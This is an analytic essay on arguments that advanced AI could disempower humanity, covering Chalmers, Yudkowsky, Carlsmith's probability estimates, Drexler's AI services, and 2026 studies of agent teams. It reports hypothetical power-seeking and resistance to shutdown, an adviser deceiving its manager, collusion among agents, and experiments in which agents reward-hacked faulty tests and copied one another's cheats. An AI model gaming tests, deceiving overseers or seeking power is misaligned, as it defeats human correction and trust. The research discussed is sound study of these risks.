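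Narayanan and Kapoor also expect defenders to use AI, which makes T1 harder to satisfy. A hacking system would face security engineers with excellent software of their own. Grace points out that an AI artist works much faster than a human of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than a human of 2022 with an AI art program. If people always have tools about as good as the most capable independent systems, those systems may never have an overwhelming lead. She says an AI agent would still have some advantages over a person with tools, because it can take its final goal into account at every stage of the work and use its own abilities without the delay of operating a separate program. She thinks avoiding that delay matters most for small, quick tasks and least for large, slow ones such as advanced science.

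The value of these tools depends on their reliability. If the defenders' systems share the attackers' aims, or can't detect the attack, adding more of them will not help. Karnofsky dismisses the balance of power for this reason, but it applies fully only to defensive systems that have aims of their own. A program that searches code for security flaws can be very useful without having aims that could conflict with its user's. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is merely a new tool but also wants strong defences, arguing that slowing them down while adversaries improve their means of attack would be especially dangerous.

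How capable AI systems would have to be also depends on what losing control means. Bales distinguishes three possibilities. *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do things. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation, though individuals might still live comfortably. A system could perhaps dominate people by controlling a few essentials, such as power grids, and might need only a few strong abilities. Complete disenfranchisement would require AI systems to prevail wherever people now make important decisions, in governments, courts, companies and armies, so the systems could have far fewer weaknesses. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely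 powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative.

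## Chalmers and Carlsmith: arguments that avoid the word intelligence

A standard reply to Bales's doubt about extremely powerful AI is the intelligence explosion. I. J. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine, pointed out that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it would surpass people. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. This would explain where the machine in T1 comes from. But the argument seems to require a quantity of intelligence that increases from each machine to the next, and the critics deny that such a quantity exists.

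In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) first states the argument in that form. He assumes that every system has some level of intelligence. He argues that people will build a machine as intelligent as an average person, then one more intelligent than anyone, and that such machines will then produce others that are far more intelligent still. The last step relies on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A critic like Kelly could dismiss this thesis as meaningless, so Chalmers then makes the argument again without the word "intelligence".

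### The explosion without intelligence

The second version uses two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that helps a system create others with more of the same capacity, and programming ability is the main example. H is any capacity that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. The argument then has three premises:

- E1. People can create a system with more G than they have.
- E2. Among the systems that follow, more G brings at least a proportionate gain in the highest level of G a system can create.
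- E3. A large enough increase in G brings any given level of H.
- E4. So G and H both rise far above the human level, unless something stops these systems from using their capacities.

Suppose human programming ability is 1, and people can build a system with an ability of 1.2. That system programs 1.2 times as well as people do, so by E2 it can build a system at least 1.2 times as good as the best that people can build, which gives $1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$. The next system reaches 1.728, and the 26th is more than a hundred times as good as a human programmer.

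This argument needs no overall score, but it still needs a scale for programming ability. E2 compares ratios, so "1.2 times as good" must be meaningful, and Michell's question about mental quantities applies to programming too. If we replaced each score with its logarithm, the systems would keep the same order, but each generation would add a fixed amount instead of multiplying, and E2 would fail. Chalmers concedes that a rescaled measure of intelligence could defeat the original argument in this way. But rescaling wouldn't change what the machines could do, which is what matters and is the subject of E3.

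E3 replaces the assumption of a single scale. If intelligence is one quantity, a system with more of it is better at everything that depends on it, including programming and military planning. If these are separate capacities, someone has to check whether they improve together. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question and warns that correlations found among people may not hold among machines. He finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise with G than that the capacity to be happy would.

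The premise is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose scientific ability gains one point whenever programming ability grows tenfold. That satisfies E3, because enough programming ability will produce any score in science. Yet the 26 generations that made programming a hundred times better would add only about two points to the science score. A defender of the takeover argument therefore needs to know both whether the important abilities rise and how fast.

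Chalmers weakens the required correlation in two ways. It has to hold only within one type of system, because designers could keep building that type. G also doesn't have to bring H directly if it brings the ability to create systems with H, much as Bostrom's nerdy AI could build the social skills it lacked. For example, a superb programmer with no charm might train a very persuasive model. But training requires a way to tell good results from bad ones. It usually takes minutes to find out whether a program passes its tests, but it may take years to learn whether advice on a peace negotiation was any good. I expect abilities with slow or unclear feedback to lag behind programming, even in systems that are excellent at AI research.

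Chalmers considers lack of motivation the obstacle most likely to stop an explosion. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might see that creating successors is not in their interest. The second possibility follows from C3, according to which most agents have reason to keep their aims unchanged. A machine that could not be sure of its successor's aims would have the same reason for caution as people do. The explosion argument also does not affect C1, since none of E1 to E3 concerns what the systems want.

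### Returns on reinvested work

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also tries to keep his argument from depending on how intelligence is defined. Early scientists asking why fire is hot would have been wrong to define fire as the release of phlogiston, because that builds a theory into the question. It was better to point at the bright, hot stuff coming off the sticks. Yudkowsky now treats his own definition of intelligence, efficient cross-domain optimization, as part of his theory rather than the question. His question is what a system gains by using its improvements to make further ones, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment.

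Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. With $k$ at 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a few of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same $k$ on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky claims only that a self-reinforcing process can behave very differently once $k$ passes 1, not that AI behaves like uranium.

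If each unit of improvement leads to $k$ more, one unit produces $1 + k + k^2 + \dots$ in total. For $k$ below 1 this adds up to $1/(1-k)$, which is 2 units when $k$ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- Fizzle, with $k$ below 1. Most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so reinvestment soon yields almost nothing.
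- Combustion, with $k$ slightly above 1. AI speeds up growth gradually, as part of a world economy in which no single system contributes much.
- Explosion, with $k$ well above 1 and short delays. A system improves its own software or obtains more hardware, and pulls away from everyone else.

In the fizzle case, a system that puts in 1,000 units of work might gain the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.908 units. If it adds that gain to its work and tries again, it gains about 6.915. Yudkowsky counters that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in ability, and that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or bigger brains. The comparison is suggestive, but different things may be difficult for natural selection and for engineers. Computer chess supports both sides. Exponentially more computing power has brought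 only steady gains in rating, but chess programs have also improved much faster than the hardware.

Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an explosion rests on "undersupported growth assumptions", and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. Diminishing returns are the main worry. If every generation improved on the last by 10%, the 49th would be over a hundred times as good as the starting point. But if a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. We can't infer which pattern to expect just from the idea of a machine that designs machines.

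This is a strong objection to the claim that the explosion is inevitable. It is a weaker objection to T1, which requires a sufficient lead over opponents, not endless growth. If $k$ is 0.9, each improvement people make is eventually worth ten, so a project with that $k$ could get far ahead of its rivals without an explosion.

### AI doing AI research

In 2010 and 2013 nobody had a machine whose returns they could measure. Skill at choosing experiments in AI research is a natural candidate for G, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models do this. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip used for AI work. The eight tasks include selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24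 human experts work with the same coding model, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

They score a model by how much chip time it saves. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Ratios on this scale are meaningful, which answers Michell's question for at least one ability on one set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Since December 2025 the best models' scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

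These results support E1, because people have now built a system that is better than they are at one part of AI research. They fit E2 but don't establish it. E2 is about whether systems with more research ability can create successors with proportionately more. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the ability of successive models, but not who or what had improved them. A feedback loop could produce an accelerating trend, but so could companies spending more on chips and researchers. To estimate $k$, we would have to know how much progress would continue if human effort and computing power stayed the same.

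The figures also give Thorstad's objection some support. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time and compared only final results with the expert's, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. At those rates, efficiency grows by a factor of 16 in a year, but final results by a factor of only about 1.8. A model that reaches the expert's result in a quarter of the time evidently doesn't achieve a final result four times as good. But the scores kept doubling, whereas in a fizzle each round of improvement would add less and less.

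To illustrate, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into an existing forecasting model. The probability of a runaway driven by research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Both results depend on the trend continuing and on the tasks being representative of research at the leading companies. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which probably favours the AI models.

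Research ability is also a profile of separate skills. *TasteVal* gives the model a problem and does not test whether it can find one worth solving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that in political science the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. Judgement about what to study is also harder to measure. Anthropic built a test of it from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers only 77% of the time.

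In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence of a deficit, because a good idea that no human had published would count as a miss.

A lagging stage can hold back the whole cycle. Suppose a project spends six weeks on experiments and four on choosing the question and judging what the answer is worth. If experiments become 16 times faster, the project takes about 4.4 weeks instead of ten, so it is only 2.3 times faster. Even faster experiments could not bring it below four weeks. When experiments take little time, though, a system may be able to compensate by trying many mediocre questions and keeping the few that work. Whether E2 holds therefore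 depends partly on whether AI systems can make up for their own poor judgement, as Bostrom assumes in his takeover argument that they can for other weaknesses.

### Carlsmith's three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argues that AI could be catastrophic without an intelligence explosion. He uses "intelligence" only as a loose name for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites readers who dislike the word to substitute the list. He grants that these abilities have many dimensions, but argues that some systems can still be better than others, just as a mansion can be better than a shack even though the quality of a house has many dimensions. His argument is about systems with three properties.

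| Property | What the system does | Steps it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | Makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world | C1, part of C2 |
| Strategic awareness | Plans with models that show what gaining and keeping power over people would lead to | C2 |
| Advanced capability | Outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today | T1 |

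The first two properties are the abilities that the convergence argument depends on, and neither requires broad or uniform intelligence. A system has strategic awareness if it can work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent a shutdown, and if it uses those answers in its plans. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan isn't itself planning unless it produces the text to achieve something.

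However, agentic planning guarantees only a weak form of C1. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner and says that a system's objectives need not be long-term or constant. A planner may therefore have no aim that a later shutdown would threaten. The later premises of his argument address whether real systems have objectives that give them a reason to seek power.

Uneven abilities can help people. Carlsmith expects early systems to provide *warning shots*, such as clumsy attempts to lie or to escape from a test environment. These would come from systems that understand the benefits of power but are bad at avoiding detection. He notes that the two abilities may be closely related, since both require a system to foresee the consequences of its actions. If they improve together, the period of clumsy attempts could be short or never occur.

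### The chain of probabilities

Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
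4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures: 95%.

The product is $0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$, or about 5%. With low and high estimates for each premise, Carlsmith got a range of about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first number, 65% by 2070, looks the most outdated. It seems low now that models choose AI experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts.

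Reviewers of the report, including several whose arguments have already come up, gave their own estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, was among the most worried. The table leaves out premises 2, 4 and 6.

| | Systems feasible (1) | Safe systems much harder (3) | Humanity loses power (5) | Overall by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
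| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |

Soares, who divided the argument differently, gave more than 77%. He and Kokotajlo worried that splitting a forecast into many stages lowers the final estimate. Someone who gives each of six premises at most 90% cannot get above 53% overall. Kokotajlo's own six numbers multiply to about 44%, well below his overall figure. Carlsmith recognised this danger and tried a version with three premises, which also gave about 5%. But he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of six, so the agreement is not a very independent check.

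Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave almost the same probability for premise 1, yet their overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Nearly all of that difference comes from premises 3 and 5, which concern whether such systems would be hard to make safe and whether people could stop them. Very little of the dispute seems to be about whether machines could have the necessary abilities.

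### How much "advanced" conceals

That reading is a little too simple, because the reviewers may not have had the same systems in mind. Carlsmith admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise. Suppose one reader imagines systems that only just meet it, and gives 90% to premise 1 and 20% to premise 5. Another imagines far stronger systems and gives 30% and 60%. The two would seem to disagree about both premises but agree about the danger, since each pair multiplies to 18%. Two readers who gave premise 1 the same probability could also be forecasting different systems.

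The standard also depends on how finely one divides up tasks. Splitting an ability into smaller ones makes dominance harder to achieve, but it makes Carlsmith's condition easier to satisfy, because a machine has to outperform humans at only some of them. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 beats experts at designing AI experiments, but that may not count as beating them at scientific research, which also includes choosing questions. Carlsmith limits this problem by requiring systems that can almost fully automate the tasks, and by counting only tasks that bring significant power. The second restriction limits it more, and whether a task brings significant power depends on the world as much as on the machine.

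The list makes a total score unnecessary, but it doesn't settle which abilities are enough. Carlsmith deliberately leaves that open. He chose a threshold that is probably necessary for danger but not sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold could be both. His systems need only beat the best individuals, unlike a system with one of Bostrom's superpowers, and he points out that they might still lose to organisations with good technology. The rest of T1 falls under premise 5, along with T2 and T3, so his 40% for that premise has to cover all of them.

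The problem is better placed there, because people can investigate it one contest at a time. They will have to keep investigating, because the abilities that bring power change as the world does. As factories, laboratories and weapons become automated, a system that can only break into computers gains control of things that once required human hands, though it may gain nothing if defenders get equally good software first.

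## Drexler's proposal: broad ability spread over many services

Carlsmith's argument is about single systems that have all three of his properties. The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that anyone needs to build such a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of AI systems that can together do any task at least as well as people. Each system does a limited job for a client, with limited time and resources. Together, the systems could be superhuman in every domain even if none of them had aims that crossed domains. This proposal is a more serious problem for the risk arguments than most criticisms, which split intelligence into separate abilities but still picture them inside one machine.

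### Learning and competence

Drexler points out that people call a child intelligent because it learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still solve hard problems. Good and Bostrom define superhuman machines by their performance, but readers easily imagine that such a machine must also keep learning and changing. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance by training a system and then releasing a version that stays fixed until they replace it. GPT-5, which could not store new long-term memories, looks much like Drexler's expert. Hendrycks and colleagues counted this inability as a gap, but Drexler sees an advantage in a fixed system, because people go on to use the same program they tested.

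Self-driving cars show how such systems can still improve. If each car meets a particular hazard once in ten years, a fleet of 100,000 meets it about 27 times a day. The developers collect data from these encounters, train a new version, test it and send it to every car, so no car has to learn by itself.

Developing new services would also be a service. Some AI systems would look for better training methods and components. Others would ask clients what they need, build a service from those components, test it, monitor its performance and use the results for the next version. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended capacity to develop new abilities. AI systems could take over more and more AI research, so progress could become extremely fast without any machine rewriting itself. In Chalmers's terms, the capacity G would belong to the research process as a whole.

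Drexler denies that most useful systems satisfy C1, the premise that a system has aims about the future. Google's translation program has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and more knowledge of history or chemistry would improve its translations without giving it a further goal. Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis against the convergence argument. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with a goal that ends when the task does, and a system with such a goal would only waste effort by gathering resources for later. He expects developers to train such waste away, leaving components with "no spare time to daydream about world domination". However, the thesis shows only that such systems are possible, not that companies will be content with them.

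He also denies that T1 holds for any single system, because other systems of similar ability, including security services, would surround it. He accepts that the collection of systems would far exceed human ability. The danger then depends largely on who directs the collection, and Drexler warns that people with bad intentions could use it.

### Who steers a building project

Suppose a company is building a school using four services, for design, costing, permits and scheduling. Before work on the frame begins, the price of steel rises. A steel frame would now cost \$2.4 million and a timber one \$2.1 million, but timber needs a new fire permit, which takes six weeks. Each week of delay costs \$40,000.

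| | Frame | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | \$2,400,000 | \$0 | \$2,400,000 |
| Timber | \$2,100,000 | \$240,000 | \$2,340,000 |

Timber saves \$60,000. The costing service can report the prices, the permits service can report the six weeks, and the scheduling service can report the cost of the delay. But somebody has to combine this information and order a new design, which is steering across domains and isn't part of any of the four services' jobs.

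Drexler would have the services present both options with their costs and risks, and leave the choice to a human manager. Whether an adviser has a reason to deceive the manager then depends on how developers score its advice. Suppose the manager dislikes delays and has a 50% chance of accepting timber after an honest account, but a 90% chance if the adviser plays down the six-week delay. If the adviser is trained to maximise the savings it brings about, the expected savings are \$30,000 with honesty and \$54,000 with deception. Drexler proposes scoring the adviser on what would happen if the manager took the advice. Recommending timber then scores \$60,000 either way, so the adviser gains nothing by deceiving the manager.

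*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an earlier online discussion, gives the extreme case of a program that has to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that a terrifying diagnosis will drive the patient to their death, and counts this as a success because the disease is gone. The reply was that a tool would separate finding an answer from choosing how to present it. This is close to Drexler's proposal and seems sound, but Drexler admits that competition could undermine it, since developers who compete for users may profit from advice that is appealing and wrong.

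The company could instead add a fifth service to coordinate the other four. To do the job well, this coordinator would need everything the convergence argument requires, including an aim that lasts until the school opens and a model of its own role among the services. It would therefore have some reason to prevent a shutdown halfway through, but its aim would end on opening day. If the company told it to maximise profits from all future projects, its aim would never end, and more money and influence would always help. Dividing the work among narrow services therefore doesn't settle C1 unless we also know the coordinator's job.

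### Why tools may turn into agents

A *tool AI* only computes, for example by classifying or predicting, and people approve and carry out every action. An *agent AI* acts on its own. The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. Agents are worth more to their owners because they don't have to wait for a person. They will also be more intelligent, because the methods that train a system to act can also train it to choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and when to consult a database or run another program. A tool that leaves those choices to people will learn more slowly and reason less well.

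The economic argument is strong for small decisions. If a building site needs 200 decisions a day and the manager spends three minutes on each, approving them takes ten hours. Drexler agrees that the need for speed will push people to hand over decisions in areas such as missile defence and financial trading. He thinks large strategic decisions are different because they leave time for thought, and a system that could make an excellent decision could also offer people excellent options to choose from. This answer is reasonable for a decision like choosing between steel and timber, but it is less reassuring when a manager has accepted the first option for three years and no longer reads the others.

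Gwern's second argument supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. A program that chooses its own experiments is acting, but it may have no aim beyond answering the question it is investigating. This kind of agency gives a system C2, the ability to tell which means serve its aims, and a short-lived version of C1.

Two other writings describe how a tool could become more like an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan a planning tool can find will often use the most capable resource its owner has, which may be the tool itself. Asked how to finish the school on time, the planning service might truthfully answer that it should run the building site itself. The owner can refuse, but would then have to settle for a worse plan. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI systems to be more effective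 tends to make them more driven, whether or not the engineers want that. They add that AI companies do want it, because customers pay for agents.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the most detailed reply to Drexler, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with him. Ngo thought it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For instance, a program might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as they do. His main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

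Ngo argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments on Drexler's proposal, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He finds it hard to see how one service could understand an idea and pass it to another that writes the essay. Ngo allows that a mind might consist of modules, but he argues that a design whose structure emerges from training will probably outcompete one in which people must understand what each module does. He also argues that people use much the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that can learn new tasks quickly, than to train them into hundreds of services.

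Ngo expects services to merge into something like an agent, even if they come first. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It may give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler considers this dangerous, and more relevant than other accounts of how AI could become a threat. Ngo also describes an *overseer service*, which combines many limited services to carry out whatever task it receives. The school's coordinator is a small example. An overseer for a large organisation would need broad knowledge of the world, and it would have to be trained on long projects because it has to follow a plan through. Drexler could divide the overseer into services too, but Ngo's first objection would apply again, because the divided version has to perform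 as well as a unified one.

Drexler's forecast makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. He writes that people will probably build unified agents eventually unless someone prevents it, because so many want to. He hopes that highly capable services will exist first and help people defend themselves. If so, his proposal changes when the convergence and takeover arguments apply, and makes T3, the premise that people and other systems cannot stop the machine, harder to satisfy when they do.

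### Could the services act as one optimizer?

Drexler argues that there is no standard way to add up the aims of several agents, in response to the concern that a collection of services might behave as though it had wide aims even if no member did. Majority votes among measures of performance can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Votes among services could do the same, and then no single ranking of outcomes would describe the group's aims. Services can also work against each other to a client's benefit, as when one proposes a design and another looks for faults. A client can also question one service without informing the others, which is impossible with a single agent.

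Although this shows that services need not add up to one agent, a process can steer without a consistent ranking or a plan. Suppose the construction company replaces its permits service every year with whichever competitor has obtained approvals fastest. After ten years, the company will have a service that is very good at obtaining approvals, perhaps because the service leaves out facts that inspectors would ask about. Suppose companies are also slow to drop services whose records are hard to transfer. The services that remain will tend to be hard to remove, although none of them aims to stay in use. The Outcome Pump similarly produced something that looked like self-protection by selecting without thinking.

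Drexler accepts much of this. He expects the collection as a whole to drift towards Bostrom's instrumental goals, as an economy does, because useful services survive and earn resources. He calls these tendencies *tropisms*, after the way plants grow towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. The distinction matters because blind selection can't anticipate that a regulator will ban a product next month and prepare for it. It could still contribute to the gradual loss of control that Sotala and Kasirzadeh describe, which doesn't require a planner. Drexler asks for more research on agent-like behaviour in linked services, and thinks an especially difficult problem is adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

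Drexler is more confident that people can prevent deliberate collusion. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that make repeated decisions and can see what the others do, and hardest among many different systems that see little of each other's work, when one honest critic is enough to expose a deception. If each of five independent critics has a 30% chance of missing a false answer, the chance that all five miss it is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If the five are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the chance is close to 30%.

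### Teams of agents in 2026

In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that agents would be useful products of AI technology and not its centre. Companies now sell agents as products. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how the Japanese company Rakuten builds custom agents for teams across its business. Google (2026) sells a system in which teams of agents work together and criticise one another for hours or days, and reports that the system has solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science.

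The best-known result of such teamwork is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote the proof on a platform called Prove2Me. The platform arranges a project as a tree of linked mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build it. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted the result, and Anthropic used a separate comparison to confirm that the agents had proved the right statement. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described how a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result.

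The division of labour looks like Drexler's. Each agent had a limited task with a clear result, and the steering was mostly in the plan, which closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof. But unlike Drexler's services, the agents all ran one general-purpose model. Only its assignment kept each agent narrow, and the agent that proved a lemma could presumably have written a business plan instead. Ngo's argument that it is more efficient to build shared faculties once has held up well. Drexler's case against T1 is weaker, because each member of such a team has broad abilities.

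Some teams also have no coordinator. Anthropic's engineering blog describes agents that work in parallel on one software project and are told to break the problem into pieces and work out what to do next. Each agent does a little of the steering, although the person who wrote the instructions chose the goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as lasting peers. Experiments with groups of Claude agents also produced collusion and sabotage. Current agents therefore seem to cooperate best when arranged roughly as Drexler recommends.

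### How cheating spread between agents

Agents that share a model or a workspace may also share failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents to test whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents cheated by making their programs return that wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

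Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code that passed the tests as "accepted". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from the word "accepted". When the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The result also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

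Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Some of the gap between 44% and 2% may therefore come from the warnings, which would have reduced the number of cheating neighbours and made agents less likely to copy them. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

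This is a problem for anyone who relies on a large number of agents for safety, because a hundred agents that can read each other's work may fail together even if each would rarely fail alone. The agents in the experiments were alike, worked in rounds and could see what others had done, all features that Drexler thinks make collusion easy. Hiding the record would slow the spread, but it would also prevent agents from building on each other's results the way the Fermat team did. That team could share its work more safely because Lean rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, whereas no comparable program can check whether a permit application is honest.

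The experiments do not show that the agents had a common aim. An agent that copied a cheat got its own code through the tests, and nothing in the task rewarded it for helping the others. Either it took the label as permission or it learned a method from the record, and Vaid finds some support for both explanations. When the cheating agent recommended its approach in the team chat, the others cheated no more than before. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, which would be odd if they had joined in a lasting plan.

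In another experiment, a copy of the workers' model reviewed their submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so sharing a model did not lead it to collude with them. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always alongside its rejection, 59 still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would prevent this.

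## Language models: how uneven their abilities are

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had narrow assignments but all ran on the same model, which had broad abilities. Both risk arguments depend on how broad such models are and on whether their abilities improve together. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires success in many domains, and Chalmers's premise E3 is that enough programming ability brings any other ability people care about. Since 2023, researchers have checked whether language models' scores show the pattern that Spearman found in people's test scores.

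### One factor behind many tests

Their method is *factor analysis*. Researchers give many models the same tests and compute the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two tests rise in step, and 0 means that one score doesn't help to predict the other. The researchers then look for the weighted total of all the scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. If there are $n$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, this total accounts for a share of

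$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}.$$

With 12 unrelated tests the share is 1/12, or about 8%. It rises to 54% if every correlation is 0.5, and to 81% if every correlation is 0.79. (Strictly, this total is a *principal component*. A factor in the narrow sense leaves out whatever is peculiar to one test, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.)

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They left open whether to call it intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned. Ruan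 and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families. They found that the largest component of performance was a weighted average of all the tests, and that smaller components reflected reasoning and programming.

The newest studies find an even larger common factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five tests, compared with the 40–60% typical in people. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.79 and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. A configuration is a model at one reasoning-effort setting, so several of the 96 can be the same model.

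Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with software tools. These matter more to the takeover argument than exam questions do, and they did not form a factor of their own. Zhu also hid each of them in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. With simple linear methods, three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one, by about 4% of the scores' variance, but with methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. A single number therefore summarises these scores well but probably leaves something out.

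Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the agreement between tests to put all models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 41 benchmarks, though many models have taken only some of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) explains how to compare models that have taken different tests. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, test 2 connects their results, and a statistical procedure can estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 166.

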